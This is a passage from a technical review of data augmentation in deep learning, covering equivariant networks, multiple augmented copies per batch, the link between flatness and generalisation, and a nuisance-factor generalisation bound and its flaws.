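*How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found a similar exchange at a larger scale. It studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Vision transformers have less built-in tolerance for shifted objects than convolutional networks, so they usually need more data or stronger augmentation.

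Steiner and colleagues tried 28 combinations of augmentation (RandAugment and mixup) and regularisation (weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth). Dropout and stochastic depth randomly switch off parts of the network during training. Their best models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images performed about as well as the same models trained without these techniques on ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger. With augmentation and longer training, models trained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat earlier ones trained on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset with 25 times more images.

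The saving was only in images, since a model needed roughly the same amount of computation to reach a given accuracy whether it had more data or better augmentation. When training on ImageNet-21k lasted 30 epochs, almost every added augmentation or regulariser hurt all but the largest models. At 300 epochs, augmentation helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones. Augmentation helped far more often than dropout and stochastic depth did, so it probably accounts for most of the tenfold saving, although that figure measures their combined effect.

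The tenfold figure also depends on the test. Steiner and colleagues compared models trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet with models trained for 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k, which takes about the same computation. Both did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet images, but the models trained on more photographs did clearly better when adapted to 19 other tasks. The extra real images therefore helped mainly on tasks other than ImageNet, the reverse of what happened with corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

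Augmentation also cannot make up for a dataset that is too small. On a pet photograph dataset with about 3,000 training images, no amount of training or tuning brought a transformer trained from scratch close to one pretrained on a large dataset. Augmentation can only vary what the base images contain, so it cannot supply the many things that 3,000 pet photographs leave out.

### Networks that ignore mirroring by design

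The most common explanation of augmentation is that it teaches invariance. A network that has seen dogs facing both ways under the same label learns that direction doesn't matter. If that were the whole benefit, a network built to ignore mirroring would do just as well without augmentation. Geiping and colleagues tested this with three kinds of flip-invariant network, all modelled on ResNet-18 and with the same number of base parameters.

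- **Prediction averaging.** The network processes both the image and its mirror image, in training and in testing, and averages the two predictions. Mirroring the input only swaps the predictions, so the average stays the same.
- **Orbit selection.** The orbit of an image under mirroring consists of the image and its mirror image. A fixed rule picks one of the two, and the network receives only that one.
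- **Constrained filters.** A network called E2CNN restricts the small grids of weights that it slides across the image, so that mirroring the input changes its internal signals in a predictable way. The final output does not change at all.

Networks with built-in invariance did better than an ordinary ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, so ignoring mirroring helps. But on small and medium-sized training sets, an ordinary network trained with random mirroring beat them all. The invariant networks caught up as the number of base images grew.

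Invariance alone therefore can't explain the gain from mirroring on smaller sets. Prediction averaging even has an advantage in testing, because it combines two predictions and the ordinary network makes only one. Geiping and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the randomness that augmentation adds to training, which they link to flatter solutions.

The experiment doesn't prove that explanation, because building in invariance changes other things too. For example, constrained filters may be harder to train, and a rule that picks one orientation may treat two very similar photographs differently. But the three designs work in quite different ways, so a flaw peculiar to one of them is unlikely to explain why all three fell behind.

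The gap between the two approaches also depends on what the network does in testing. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained networks with 1,185 parameters to classify points in a plane, using labels that stay the same when the plane turns by a known angle. One network averaged its outputs over all the rotated copies of a point in both training and testing. Another averaged only in training and used just the original point in testing, and it failed to reach 80% accuracy in cases where the first succeeded. When it averaged in testing too, the two gave identical results, as expected, because they then carry out the same computation. Averaging over rotations of the wrong angle was worse than no averaging.

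In theory, a network with the right symmetry needs fewer examples by a factor equal to the number of transformations, or two for mirroring. Geiping and colleagues measured a factor of 1.88 for random mirroring, close to the predicted two. Adly also tried to measure the factor directly, but the study is small and exploratory, and its more cautious margin of error includes the possibility that the number of examples needed does not fall.

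### Molecules, proteins and other physical systems

Mirroring produces only two versions of an image, but a molecule can be rotated to any orientation. Its energy stays the same, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if its outputs transform along with its inputs, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change.

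Many designers of scientific models used to build this symmetry in, but several have recently stopped. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, the part of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, that produces the final structure was equivariant, but the corresponding part of AlphaFold 3 is not. AlphaFold 3 instead applies random rotations and shifts to its inputs. *3D-GSRD* (2025), which describes a model of molecules, gives the usual reasons for this choice, which are that equivariant networks need computationally intensive extra operations and restrict the kinds of features a model can use.

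*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a protein model from Apple with 3 billion parameters, is the largest of the recent examples here. It uses standard transformer blocks and was trained on about 9 million protein structures, most of them predicted by other programs. The model learned rotational symmetry only from random rotations during training. It was competitive with the leading protein models, but it differs from them in so many ways that its success doesn't show whether leaving rotational symmetry out of the architecture helped or hurt.

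Training with random rotations teaches a model rotational symmetry, though not perfectly. *Proteina* (2025) reports that a protein model trained this way became approximately equivariant. In *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025), a transformer trained on only 100 examples overfitted badly when the coordinates stayed fixed. With a new random rotation at each epoch, its training and validation losses were nearly the same.

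Controlled comparisons are less favourable to augmentation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide. They compared a standard transformer, the same transformer with augmentation, and an equivariant transformer, varying the number of distinct training examples while keeping total computation fixed.

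With few examples, the equivariant transformer did far better than the standard one. Augmentation closed the gap if training lasted thousands of epochs. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, but the equivariant transformer still did better. At every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, its error was about half that of the standard transformer. However, these budgets count theoretical operations, and real training times for the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten. A standard transformer that runs more efficiently on existing hardware might therefore close some or all of the gap.

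Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of networks with built-in rotational symmetry grew with scale. They trained several networks to predict the energies and forces of molecules, using up to 34 million examples. Ten times more computation cut the error by about 28% for a network with no built-in symmetry and by about 60% for the network with the most detailed built-in symmetry. The networks also differ in other ways, including how many atoms each step of the calculation takes into account, so symmetry may not be responsible for the whole difference.

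One experiment comes close to directly testing whether augmented copies can stand in for new data. The network without built-in symmetry was trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, its error initially fell at the expected rate, then departed from the trend as the network overfitted. With random rotations, its error followed nearly the same curve as that of a network that saw a new molecule every time, so rotated molecules worked about as well as new ones. The equivariant network's lead over the augmented network still grew with more computation.

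A compromise is to leave the network unconstrained but give it an extra training goal that rewards equivariance. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes such a model, which performed about as well as leading equivariant models and 40% to 60% better than a baseline with augmentation alone. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a simpler version, in which the network also had to make correct predictions for five rotated copies of each molecule. This did not change how fast the error fell with computation, and training took six times as much computation.

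Built-in symmetry can also outperform augmentation at small scale, unlike in the mirroring experiment. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), small networks estimated a physical quantity from black-and-white images. Augmentation improved all the ordinary networks, but the equivariant ones still generalised better. The results may differ because a task in physics usually has an exact symmetry, and getting it wrong directly increases a network's error, whereas an image classifier only has to choose the right class.

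Some symmetries are also much easier to learn from copies than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise objects from sets of points in space, with a limited number of transformed copies of each. On a standard set of ten object types, it learned to ignore shifts and changes of size from a few copies. Rotations took more copies, and combined shifts and rotations were harder still. On an artificial dataset, the network needed far more copies to learn transformations that distort angles, such as shears, and even then it was less accurate and less invariant.

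## Several augmented copies of an image in one batch

Geiping and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps partly by making training more random. If so, changing the randomness alone should change the accuracy. One test keeps the base images, the augmentation policy and the total computation fixed, and varies only how the augmented copies are arranged. Ordinary training puts one augmented copy of an image in a batch and draws another in the next epoch. The alternative puts several copies of the same image in one batch. Both arrangements use the same number of copies of each image over the whole run, so that number can't explain a difference in accuracy.

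### Two sources of randomness in a gradient

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. The size of the step depends on the learning rate η. If a batch holds U different images and n copies of each, the step is

w ← w − η · (1/(U·n)) Σᵤ Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w; Tᵤᵢ(xᵤ), yᵤ).

This gradient is only an estimate of the gradient of the full augmented loss, and it varies for two reasons: the choice of images and the choice of transformations. If both choices are independent random draws, the variance of the estimate is

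V_img/U + V_aug/(U·n).

V_img measures how much the gradient differs between images after averaging over all transformations of each image, and V_aug measures how much it differs between augmented copies of one image.

Extra copies can either enlarge the batch or replace other images in it. If the number of different images, U, stays the same, n copies of each make the batch n times larger, which reduces the noise from augmentation but not the noise from the choice of images. If the total batch size B = U·n stays the same, the batch contains fewer different images, and the variance becomes (n·V_img + V_aug)/B. The noise from the choice of images then grows n-fold, while the noise from augmentation stays the same.

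Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *Augment your batch*, measured how similar the gradients of pairs of images are. After five epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the gradients of an image and its cropped or mirrored copy had a median correlation of 0.56. The median was 0.42 for two images of the same class and −0.04 for images of different classes. At the end of training the figures were 0.13, 0.04 and 0, so by then even copies of one image gave only weakly correlated gradients.

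### What repeated copies do to accuracy

Hoffer and colleagues increased the batch size in proportion to the number of copies and kept the original learning rates and numbers of epochs. With 40 copies of each image, the accuracy of a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10 with Cutout rose from 93.7% to 95.43%. On ImageNet, four copies raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 76.86%. These runs processed 40 and four times as many inputs as their baselines, so the extra inputs alone might explain the gains.

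A further comparison removes that difference. One ResNet-44 was trained on batches of 640 different images, and another on batches of 64 images with ten augmented copies of each. The first ran for ten times as many epochs, so both took the same number of steps and used each image equally often. The first reached 93.07% accuracy, and the second did about half a percentage point better.

Their explanation concerns which solutions training can settle into. Near a solution that fits every example perfectly, training is stable if

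λ_max < 2/η,

where λ_max is the largest curvature of the loss on any single batch. A high learning rate therefore rules out solutions where the loss on some batch curves steeply. A large batch of different images averages out the steep ones, which lets training settle into solutions that small batches would exclude. Copies of one image resemble each other, so averaging over them hides less. This makes a large batch with copies behave more like a small batch without them, but as Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) point out in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, it doesn't explain why the large batch can do better than the small one.

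In more careful experiments, Fort and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-100 with mirroring and random crops, tuning the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each number of augmented copies per image. They left out batch normalisation because it rescales signals using averages over the batch, so the mix of images in a batch affects it.

On CIFAR-100, each batch held 64 different images and grew with the number of copies of each. The network's best accuracy was 74.1% with one copy, after 256 epochs, and 74.3% with sixteen copies, after 128 epochs. Without augmentation it reached only 61.4%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.9% with one copy and 78.4% with eight. Reducing the noise from augmentation therefore helped, but much less than augmentation itself, and the better runs needed eight times the computation on CIFAR-100 and twice the computation on ImageNet.

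The fixed-batch results are more striking because they require no extra computation. With 1,024 inputs per batch, accuracy on CIFAR-100 after the same number of steps was 72.1% with one copy of each image and 73.7% with four. *MultiGrain* (2019) had already reported a gain from repeated copies at an unchanged batch size. Fort and colleagues also found that networks trained with more copies fitted the training set more slowly, so the advantage appeared only on new images. In small batches, the gain usually required somewhat more steps.

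Fort and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps because it changes the average loss to the L_aug that the policy defines, and that the randomness of sampling augmentations does harm. The gain at a fixed batch size isn't enough to show this, because both arrangements have the same noise from augmentation and differ only in the noise from the choice of images. They therefore also compared runs at the same temperature, their term for the ratio of the learning rate to the number of different images in a batch. At a given temperature, the noise from the choice of images is the same, and using more copies reduces the noise from augmentation.

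The number of copies made almost no difference at low temperatures. At high temperatures, training became unstable with few copies, but with many copies it still worked and reached the best accuracies. So in these experiments, augmentation noise did harm mostly by preventing the use of high learning rates, which many earlier studies had linked to better generalisation.

Two findings by Fort and colleagues complicate this account. When they put the copies in neighbouring batches instead of the same one, a moderate number still raised accuracy, although no step averaged over copies of one image. When training lasted much longer than the best number of epochs, one copy of each image did better than several. They take this to mean that augmentation noise can reduce overfitting in over-trained networks.

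### Noisier training and flatter solutions

Geiping and colleagues studied ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the randomness from augmentation is itself beneficial.

To measure gradient noise, they froze the network every ten epochs, computed the gradient on many random batches of 128 base images, and took the root of the average squared distance from the mean gradient. To measure flatness, they moved the finished network's parameters in random directions until its loss on unaugmented images reached 1.0. Flatness is the average distance moved, so a larger number means a flatter solution. Both measures adjust for the size of the weights in each filter, because a network can often compute the same function with smaller weights, and a shift of fixed size would then raise the loss more.

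They compared four ways of supplying the copies, and the table gives the results for two of their three policies. A network trained without augmentation had a noise of 13.2 and a flatness of 11.4.

| Copies in training | Noise, mirroring and crops | Flatness, mirroring and crops | Noise, TrivialAugment combination | Flatness, TrivialAugment combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New copy at each use | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
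| Several new copies in the same batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Four fixed copies, in random batches | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Four fixed copies, all in the same batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

The noise falls from the top row to the bottom for every policy, and the flatness nearly always falls with it. The noise figures are from the end of training. Early on, the gradients were noisier without augmentation, but that noise soon vanished as the network overfitted, while random augmentation kept the noise up. Part of the reason may be that a network can't perfectly fit an endless supply of new copies, so its gradients never shrink to zero.

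### Whether the two conclusions conflict

The two papers agree about the noise, since the second row of the table shows the reduction that the formula predicts when a growing batch contains several copies of each image. Fort and colleagues also measured test accuracy, while the comparison of the four arrangements reports only noise and flatness. That comparison used one learning-rate schedule throughout, whereas Fort and colleagues found that the number of copies matters mainly at high learning rates.

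There is therefore a contradiction only if flatter solutions generalise better, and the flatness figures give reason to doubt that they do. With mirroring and crops, four fixed copies per image produced a sharper solution than no augmentation (a flatness of 10.1 against 11.4). Yet on CINIC-10, four fixed copies with the same policy were worth almost three times the base set. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain from a few extra distinct inputs does not require a flatter solution.

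Geiping and colleagues also repeated the measurements with a MobileNetV2 network on CIFAR-100. Random mirroring and cropping barely changed its noise or flatness (flatness was 7.79 with augmentation and 7.78 without). When they varied the size of the base set, flatness correlated strongly with the exchange rate for the weaker policies but not for TrivialAugment, whose networks were about equally flat at every size. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the TrivialAugment networks may be "artificially" flat.

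### How well flatness predicts generalisation

The usual argument for flat solutions is that they tolerate imprecise parameters, so they take less information to describe and should depend less on the details of one training sample. The evidence is mixed. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study of more than 10,000 networks, in which two measures that combined sharpness with parameter size scored 0.36 and 0.40, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the generalisation gaps.

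Cheng and colleagues got better results by treating sharpness and complexity as separate quantities. They took pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. For a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, with parameter size as the measure of complexity, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness very close to the solution, which is no better than guessing. It happened in only 3.4% when they measured sharpness over larger shifts of the parameters. This supports using the kind of measure Geiping and colleagues used. The method clearly failed only for a Wide-ResNet without normalisation layers, the same type of network that Fort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100. For this network, every combination of measures Cheng and colleagues tried gave the wrong prediction in at least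 27% of pairs.

The link between sharpness and the generalisation gap also depends on what makes the networks differ. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), sharper networks had larger gaps when they differed in batch size, but not when they differed in optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Sharpness and the gap showed no correlation across 20 runs of a ResNet-20 that differed only in random seed, although 20 runs can reliably detect only a strong correlation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that flat solutions may generalise poorly when training data are scarce, which is when augmentation usually helps most.

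Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that a small change to an input has the same effect on a network's output as some small change to the network's parameters. If the loss stays low on all slightly altered images, it must then also stay low when the parameters change slightly, which means the solution is flat. Their theorem requires the augmentation policy to produce every image within some distance of the original. Mirroring and cropping can't do that, because they produce only 162 possible versions of a CIFAR-10 image.

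In their experiments, the three policies that at least occasionally produce a near-copy of the original image (AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix) gave flatter solutions than no augmentation on all three measures, and reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR images. For DeepAugment, which alters images by passing them through another network, the results depended on the measure. On CIFAR-10, its solution was less than half as sharp as the unaugmented one by one measure (67 against 167), but slightly sharper by another (11.1 against 10.3). Its error on corrupted images was a little higher than without augmentation. Staying closest to the original did not help most. AugMix produced the most near-copies on CIFAR-100, but its corruption error was 42.6%, against 35.1% for PixMix.

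Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained several types of network with and without random rotations and crops, giving each pair the same starting parameters and order of data. The networks trained with augmentation often ended in sharper solutions and still generalised better. Weight decay had a similar effect, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat solutions.

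One possible reason comes from a smaller experiment, in which Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network still classified all the test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed, because fitting a boundary into a narrower gap leaves less room for error in the parameters. Augmentation may likewise force a network to learn a more exact boundary.

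Their measures may also explain part of the disagreement with Geiping and colleagues. All three measures describe the loss very near the solution, where Cheng and colleagues found sharpness least informative. Geiping and colleagues instead moved the parameters until the loss had risen to 1.0. A network's loss can rise steeply close to the solution, yet the parameters may still have to move far before it reaches 1.0.

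## A generalisation bound based on nuisance factors

Zheng and colleagues base a theory of generalisation on what a transformation changes in an image, which measurements of noise and flatness don't capture. AutoAugment showed that training sets of equal size give different accuracies under different augmentation policies, and Zheng and colleagues say this "critically contradicts" the traditional theories. This claim is too strong, since those theories set only an upper limit, but a bound that distinguished between the policies would be more useful.

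### Two kinds of factor

Zheng and colleagues suppose that a fixed function generates every image from a list of hidden factors. In a photograph labelled "dog", the legs, the tail and the pattern of the nose are task factors, which must change when the label changes. The dog's size, its position and the background are nuisance factors, which can vary while the label stays the same.

The i.i.d. assumption covers both task and nuisance factors. If 90% of the training dogs stand on grass, then 90% of the dogs in the photographs the model is later used on must stand on grass too. Zheng and colleagues replace this with a weaker assumption, "independent and task-identically distributed". Examples must still be independent, but only the task factors and the label need the same distribution in training and in use. The distribution of backgrounds can differ from one example to the next. Randomly changing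 a photograph's colours breaks the i.i.d. assumption but not this one, as long as the legs and tail stay recognisable.

### The bound for models that ignore nuisance factors

Theorem 1 covers a class of models whose predictions depend only on the task factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

gap ≤ √( 2(TK ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

K is the number of labels, and T is the number of possible combinations of task factor values. If the only task factors were four ear shapes, five tails and five muzzles, T would be 100.

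CIFAR-10 has K = 10 and n = 50,000. With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is √(2 × (693.1 + 4.6) / 50,000), or about 0.17. With T = 10,000 it is about 1.67, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound passes 1 at about 3,600 combinations, and twelve yes-or-no factors give 4,096. Nobody knows T for real photographs, so the actual bound for CIFAR-10 is unknown.

The proof sorts the training examples into a table with T rows, one for each combination of task factors, and K columns, one for each label. The model gives the same answer for every example in a row, so the gap cannot exceed the total difference between the observed and expected frequencies in the cells. By a standard inequality, this total exceeds λ with probability at most 2^(TK)·exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this probability bound equal to δ and solving for λ gives the theorem. The table does not include nuisance factors,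 so their distribution can change without affecting the bound.

Theorem 1 is still a sample-size bound, and it is not tight. There are at most K^T ways to assign a label to each row, so the classical bound for a finite class also applies to these models. The classical bound is about 0.05 for T = 100 and 0.48 for T = 10,000. The new part of Theorem 1 is its weaker assumption about the data.

### The cost of depending on nuisance factors

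Real networks do use backgrounds and positions. Zheng and colleagues measure this dependence by the entropy of the prediction Ŷ once the task factors G_Y are known. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, and here it is zero if the task factors settle the answer. A model has dependence γ if

H(Ŷ | G_Y) ≤ γ.

Theorem 2 then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model h from the class has true error

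L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε + γ/log 2.

The first term is the error of the best model h′ in the class. The second, ε, is twice the gap that a bound such as Theorem 1 allows for models that use only the task factors. In the example with T = 100, ε is 0.33. Dividing γ by log 2 expresses the entropy in bits.

Suppose a model trained on n = 50,000 base examples gives its usual answer for each combination of task factors on 90% of images, and one other answer on the rest, depending on the background. The entropy is 0.47 bits, so the theorem allows an error up to 0.80 above the best model's. If augmentation raises the share of usual answers to 99% with the same n, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits and the error bound to 0.41 above the best model's. Collecting more photographs could not reduce the bound this much if the model's dependence on the background stayed the same, because the entropy does not shrink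 as n grows.

In this theory, an augmentation that varies only nuisance factors lowers the bound only through γ, leaving n, T and K unchanged. Zheng and colleagues say that augmentation also increases the size of the training data, but the copies cannot count as extra examples in their theorem because copies of one photograph are not independent.

Bouyahia and colleagues prove a bound that treats changes to nuisance factors differently from Theorem 2. Its first term penalises any shift in the distribution of whole images, including a harmless change of background. This term vanishes if the augmentation leaves the distribution unchanged, or if the test images have the same augmented distribution. Theorem 2 has no penalty for a new distribution of backgrounds if the model ignores them. However, it lacks the other bound's term that shrinks as the number of copies grows.

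### Which models Theorem 2 covers

As printed, the theorem applies to every model in the class, which cannot be right. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has γ = 0 because its output never varies. With ten equally common image classes, its error is 0.9. But if the model class also contains a perfect classifier, the theorem bounds the constant classifier's error at 0.33.

Near the end of their proof, Zheng and colleagues use the fact that the learning algorithm picks the model with the lowest training error, so the theorem applies only to that model, the empirical risk minimiser. For other models, the argument at most limits the gap between training error and true error. The constant classifier has almost no gap because it is wrong on about 90% of both training images and new images.

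A second problem is in the proof's comparison of the model h with a simpler one, which uses only the task factors and always gives h's most common answer for each combination of them. The two models differ on at most a fraction γ/(2 log 2) of images. Bounding the gap for h requires allowing for this disagreement on both the training images and new ones, but the proof counts it only once. Counting it twice doubles the last term of the theorem to 2γ/log 2, unless the best model in the class uses only task factors, in which case the printed term is still correct. With the doubled term, the bound for the model with 90% agreement is above 1.

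The more serious gap is that a small γ on new images guarantees nothing about the training images. For example, a lookup table could store the correct label of every training photograph and answer "cat" to any other. Its training error is zero, so it is an empirical risk minimiser. Its answer never varies on new photographs, so γ is practically zero, yet it is wrong on 90% of them. The theorem requires the model to agree with the same task-factor rule on both the training images and new ones, which amounts to assuming that it has not memorised the training set. The experiments with random labels showed that large networks can memorise.

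Zheng and colleagues argue that, in those experiments, shuffling the labels means the task factors no longer go with the same labels in training as in testing, so they become nuisance factors that drive the predictions. That is a reasonable description, but it means that the theorem's assumption fails in that case.

### Balancing a factor

Two further theorems link augmentation to γ. Theorem 4 describes the model that minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. Among models given the same set of factors, the one with the lowest loss outputs, for each input, the label frequencies of the training examples that share its values of those factors.

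For example, take 100 blurry photographs with the same animal outline, 60 of dogs and 40 of cats. Grass appears behind 54 of the dogs and 4 of the cats. For a model that uses both the outline and the background, the best predicted probability of "dog" is 54/58, or 93%, on grass and 6/42, or 14%, elsewhere. If augmentation then replaces the backgrounds so that half the dogs and half the cats stand on grass, the best prediction becomes 60% with either background, so the background no longer helps the model identify the animal.

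More generally, Theorem 5 states that if a factor is statistically independent of the label and of all the other factors in the training set, the best model for that set ignores it. This explains how unrealistic augmentations can help. Random erasing, a relative of Cutout, covers part of each image with a rectangle of random size, shape and position. The rectangle is a new nuisance factor, but the policy draws it independently of everything else, so the best model ignores it. Real objects that hide part of a dog may then affect the model's predictions less too.

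Independence from the other factors is hard to achieve with only one augmented copy of each image, so the number of copies matters, although the theorem does not mention it. Suppose a policy mirrors each photograph at random once, before training. The direction a photograph faces is then unrelated to its label. But no two photographs share all their other details, so a network that sees those details can associate each photograph with the one direction it was shown in. Showing every photograph in both directions equally often removes this association. This fits the static control on CIFAR-10, in which one fixed augmented version of each image almost never helped.

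Theorem 5 guarantees invariance only on the training set. When every training image has a unique combination of factors, the best model in Theorem 4 returns each image's own label, and the theorem does not cover combinations absent from the training set.

Theorem 3 is meant to let an engineer deal with nuisance factors one at a time, by showing that their separate influences on the prediction add up to at least their joint influence. This is false in general. For example, a model might answer "dog" when a picture has either grass or bright light but not both, with each present in half the pictures independently. Neither grass nor light alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it.

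### Experiments with balanced factors

Zheng and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 20 input features and two classes, each with 2,500 training and 2,500 test examples. The first ten features kept the same distribution in both sets, while the last ten got a newly drawn distribution for every test example. The model was a weighted sum of the features passed through a sigmoid, and they averaged the results over 100 such datasets.

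To find the features most likely to mislead the model, they computed the entropy of the label given each nuisance feature in the training data. A low entropy means the feature predicts the label well. Ranking the features by this entropy closely matched ranking them by the model's weights, except among the weakest features. They then replaced one nuisance feature at a time with random numbers. The replaced feature's weight fell almost to zero and test accuracy rose, with the largest gains for the features that had the largest weights.

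The training set stayed the same size, so extra examples cannot explain the gain. But the experiment was bound to favour the theory, because the researchers built the test data so that those ten features were useless. Replacing a feature with random numbers is also much the same as deleting it, and engineers can rarely delete a single factor from a photograph.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used random erasing with VGG-16, ResNet-20 and DenseNet. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues made the erased rectangle's area and proportions depend on the label. Nine classes each had their own range of areas and proportions, and the tenth had no rectangle. Each image followed this rule with probability α, and otherwise its rectangle was independent of the label. They then counted the test images whose predictions differed from those of a network trained without erasing.

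About 10% of predictions changed even at α = 0, and the figure rose appreciably only when α exceeded 0.8. This threshold is surprisingly high, because at α = 0.8 the rectangle alone would identify the class about 80% of the time. The networks evidently relied mainly on the picture. Zheng and colleagues conclude that in practice a policy need only weaken the link between a nuisance factor and the label, which is useful because engineers can seldom remove the link entirely.

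Test error rose with the share of changed predictions, but that share is a crude measure of invariance. Two separately trained networks will disagree on some images anyway, and a network that corrects its predecessor's mistakes also changes predictions. The sharp rise near α = 1 may also be partly due to the tenth class. If only that class has training images without a rectangle, ordinary test images, which have no rectangle either, will look like members of it.

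The other experiment changed only the position of the rectangle. Objects in CIFAR-10 are usually near the centre, so a rectangle there is more likely to hide a task factor. One policy placed the rectangle more often near the edges, with density 4|x − 0.5| for each coordinate x, which runs from 0 to 1 across the image. Another placed it more often near the centre, with density 2 − 4|x − 0.5|, and a third placed it uniformly at random. If the two coordinates are independent, both fall in the middle half of their range with probability 1/16 under the first policy, 9/16 under the second and 4/16 under the third.

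Erasing at the periphery gave the lowest test error on all three networks, and erasing at the centre did worse than erasing uniformly. The number of examples cannot explain this order, because all three policies apply the same kind of transformation to the same images and can produce a practically unlimited variety of copies. The result supports the advice not to alter task factors. It isn't specific evidence for this theory, though, because affinity would probably give the same order, since a network trained on clean images should lose less accuracy when the rectangle misses the object.

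### Telling the two kinds apart

Under the theory, an engineer should vary the nuisance factors and leave the task factors unchanged, but the theory provides no method for distinguishing the two. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least some nuisance factors are already known. Their entropy measure ranks these known factors but cannot identify new ones, because a good task factor also predicts the label well.

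Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that examples and labels alone cannot settle the question. Their illustration uses handwritten digits in two shapes and two colours. Shape matches the label in 75% of the examples and colour in 85%. Two quite different processes produce exactly these data:

- Shape determines the label, apart from 25% random errors. Colour merely follows the label, in 80% of cases in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
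- Colour determines the label, apart from 15% random errors. Shape merely follows the label, in 80% of cases in one half and 70% in the other.

If nobody records which half each example came from, the two processes produce pooled data with the same frequency of every combination of shape, colour and label. Randomly recolouring the digits would be right for the first process but would destroy the only reliable signal in the second.

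An existing dataset of coloured digits follows the first process, and Lin and colleagues built a variant that follows the second. They tested several methods on both, using images where the unreliable factor matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training relied on colour and scored 14.5% where shape was the reliable factor and 80.1% where colour was. EIIL, which infers how to split the data into groups, scored 67.2% and 17.8% respectively. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every group, was given the true groups and scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

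So the knowledge has to come from outside the examples, and an augmentation policy is one way to supply it. Someone who chooses to recolour the digits is treating colour as a nuisance factor. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about networks that learn without labels, by giving similar internal representations to two augmented copies of an image. In its theory, the choice of augmentation determines which factors count as content (those it leaves unchanged) and which count as style (those it varies).

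In practice, augmentations may not separate nuisance factors from the rest as expected. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven objects from known factors to compare changing a factor itself with altering the finished image. When they changed only the hues in the rendering, a simple classifier could predict the object's class from the network's representation every time. When they distorted the colours of the finished image instead, it was correct only 42% of the time. Rotating the finished image changed the object's position as well as its orientation. With small crops and colour distortion combined, the classifier was correct every time, but with small crops alone it did no better than chance.

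### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

The first of the two processes for coloured digits is a standard case of confounding, in which something other than the label's real causes makes a feature look informative. The surest remedy is to intervene, for example by moving some cows to the desert and photographing them there to train a model to recognise cows anywhere. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, argue that augmentation can imitate such an experiment.

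In their model, a hidden cause, such as the country where someone took the photograph, influences both the animal and the landscape. The landscape produces features h_d, such as background colours, and the animal produces features h_y, such as its shape. A function f combines them into the image. An augmentation simulates an intervention if altering the finished image has the same effect as altering h_d before the image exists:

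aug( f(h_d, h_y) ) = f( do(h_d), h_y ).

Here do(h_d) means setting those features at random, regardless of what the landscape would have produced. This breaks their link with the animal, so they no longer predict the label. The intervention is the causal counterpart of balancing a nuisance factor.

Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations when the training images come from several known domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each candidate augmentation, they train a classifier to identify an image's domain. They keep the augmentation that makes this hardest, along with any that are statistically as good. The table gives the final model's average accuracy on domains it never saw in training.

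| Test | No augmentation | Selected augmentations | All augmentations on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at a new angle | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Digits with colours that mislead | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| Pictures in a new style | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

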